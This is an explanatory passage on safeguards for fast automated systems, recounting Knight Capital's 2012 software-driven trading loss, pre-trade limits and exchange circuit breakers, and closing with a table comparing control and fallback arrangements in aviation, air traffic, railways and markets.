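On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The cause was conventional software. According to the 2013 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a different trading function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never removed it, so orders that reached the eighth server activated it again.

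The old function kept sending orders because it no longer registered when they had been filled. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these as alarms, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

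Forty-five minutes is enough time for people to act, but the losses grew by about $10 million a minute while they looked for the cause. They needed a way to stop the orders before finding the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million for every second of trading, so a working limit would have stopped the orders within about a second.

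The SEC already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to use *pre-trade limits*. Before an order leaves the firm, software must check that it doesn't exceed preset credit or capital limits and that its price and size aren't obviously wrong. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under this rule.

Exchanges have their own safeguards that halt trading. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, a *circuit breaker* normally halts US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares have price bands based on their average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's shares at $100, the band typically runs from $95 to $105. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses it for five minutes.

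Even a short pause in trading can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automatic selling helped drive down the price of a major share-index future within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in it for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price recovered. The pause was too short for most people to analyse the market, but it interrupted the cycle in which programs reacted to each other's sales.

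Critics object that traders may rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move in the index and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. The two thresholds were close together, so this is stronger evidence against that design than against all pauses. Pauses can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual securities almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds that held the halted shares.

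Pre-trade limits have different weaknesses. A limit has to leave room for a firm's busiest legitimate day, so it may allow large losses on an ordinary one. Each firm checks only its own orders, so 50 firms with similar learned models could all sell at once without any exceeding its limit. The checks also slow orders slightly. The money lost to this delay is small compared with Knight Capital's loss, but a firm that competes in microseconds has an incentive to keep the checks minimal.

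Stopping the orders doesn't remove the risk either. Knight still owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and had to sell them at a loss.

### The four domains compared

| Domain | Time available | Controller | Role of people | Fallback | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A few seconds to avoid the ground; 15 to 35 seconds to avoid another aircraft | Conventional; learned AI on test flights | Pilots can override a pull-up, but must follow traffic instructions | An escape manoeuvre, then normal flight | Late intervention needs a strong escape manoeuvre; conflicting orders need a fixed priority |
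| Air traffic | About 2 minutes after a conflict alert; up to 2 hours for sectors | Conventional alerts; learned AI in trials | Controllers decide, and can switch tools off | Controllers separate aircraft without the tool, usually with less traffic | Early action needs smaller corrections; shared records reveal repeated errors |
| Railways | Seconds for signals; minutes to hours for rescheduling | Conventional interlocking; learned rescheduling in development | Dispatchers approve plans, or set priorities and review results | Stopped trains, for a limited time | A reliable guard makes planning mistakes cheaper, but only for the hazards it checks |
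| Markets | Microseconds per order; usually 5 to 15 minutes in a pause | Conventional limits around conventional and learned trading programs | Firms and exchanges set limits; people investigate during a pause | No new orders, though existing holdings can still lose value | If people set the pace, they can slow it; stop first and diagnose later |
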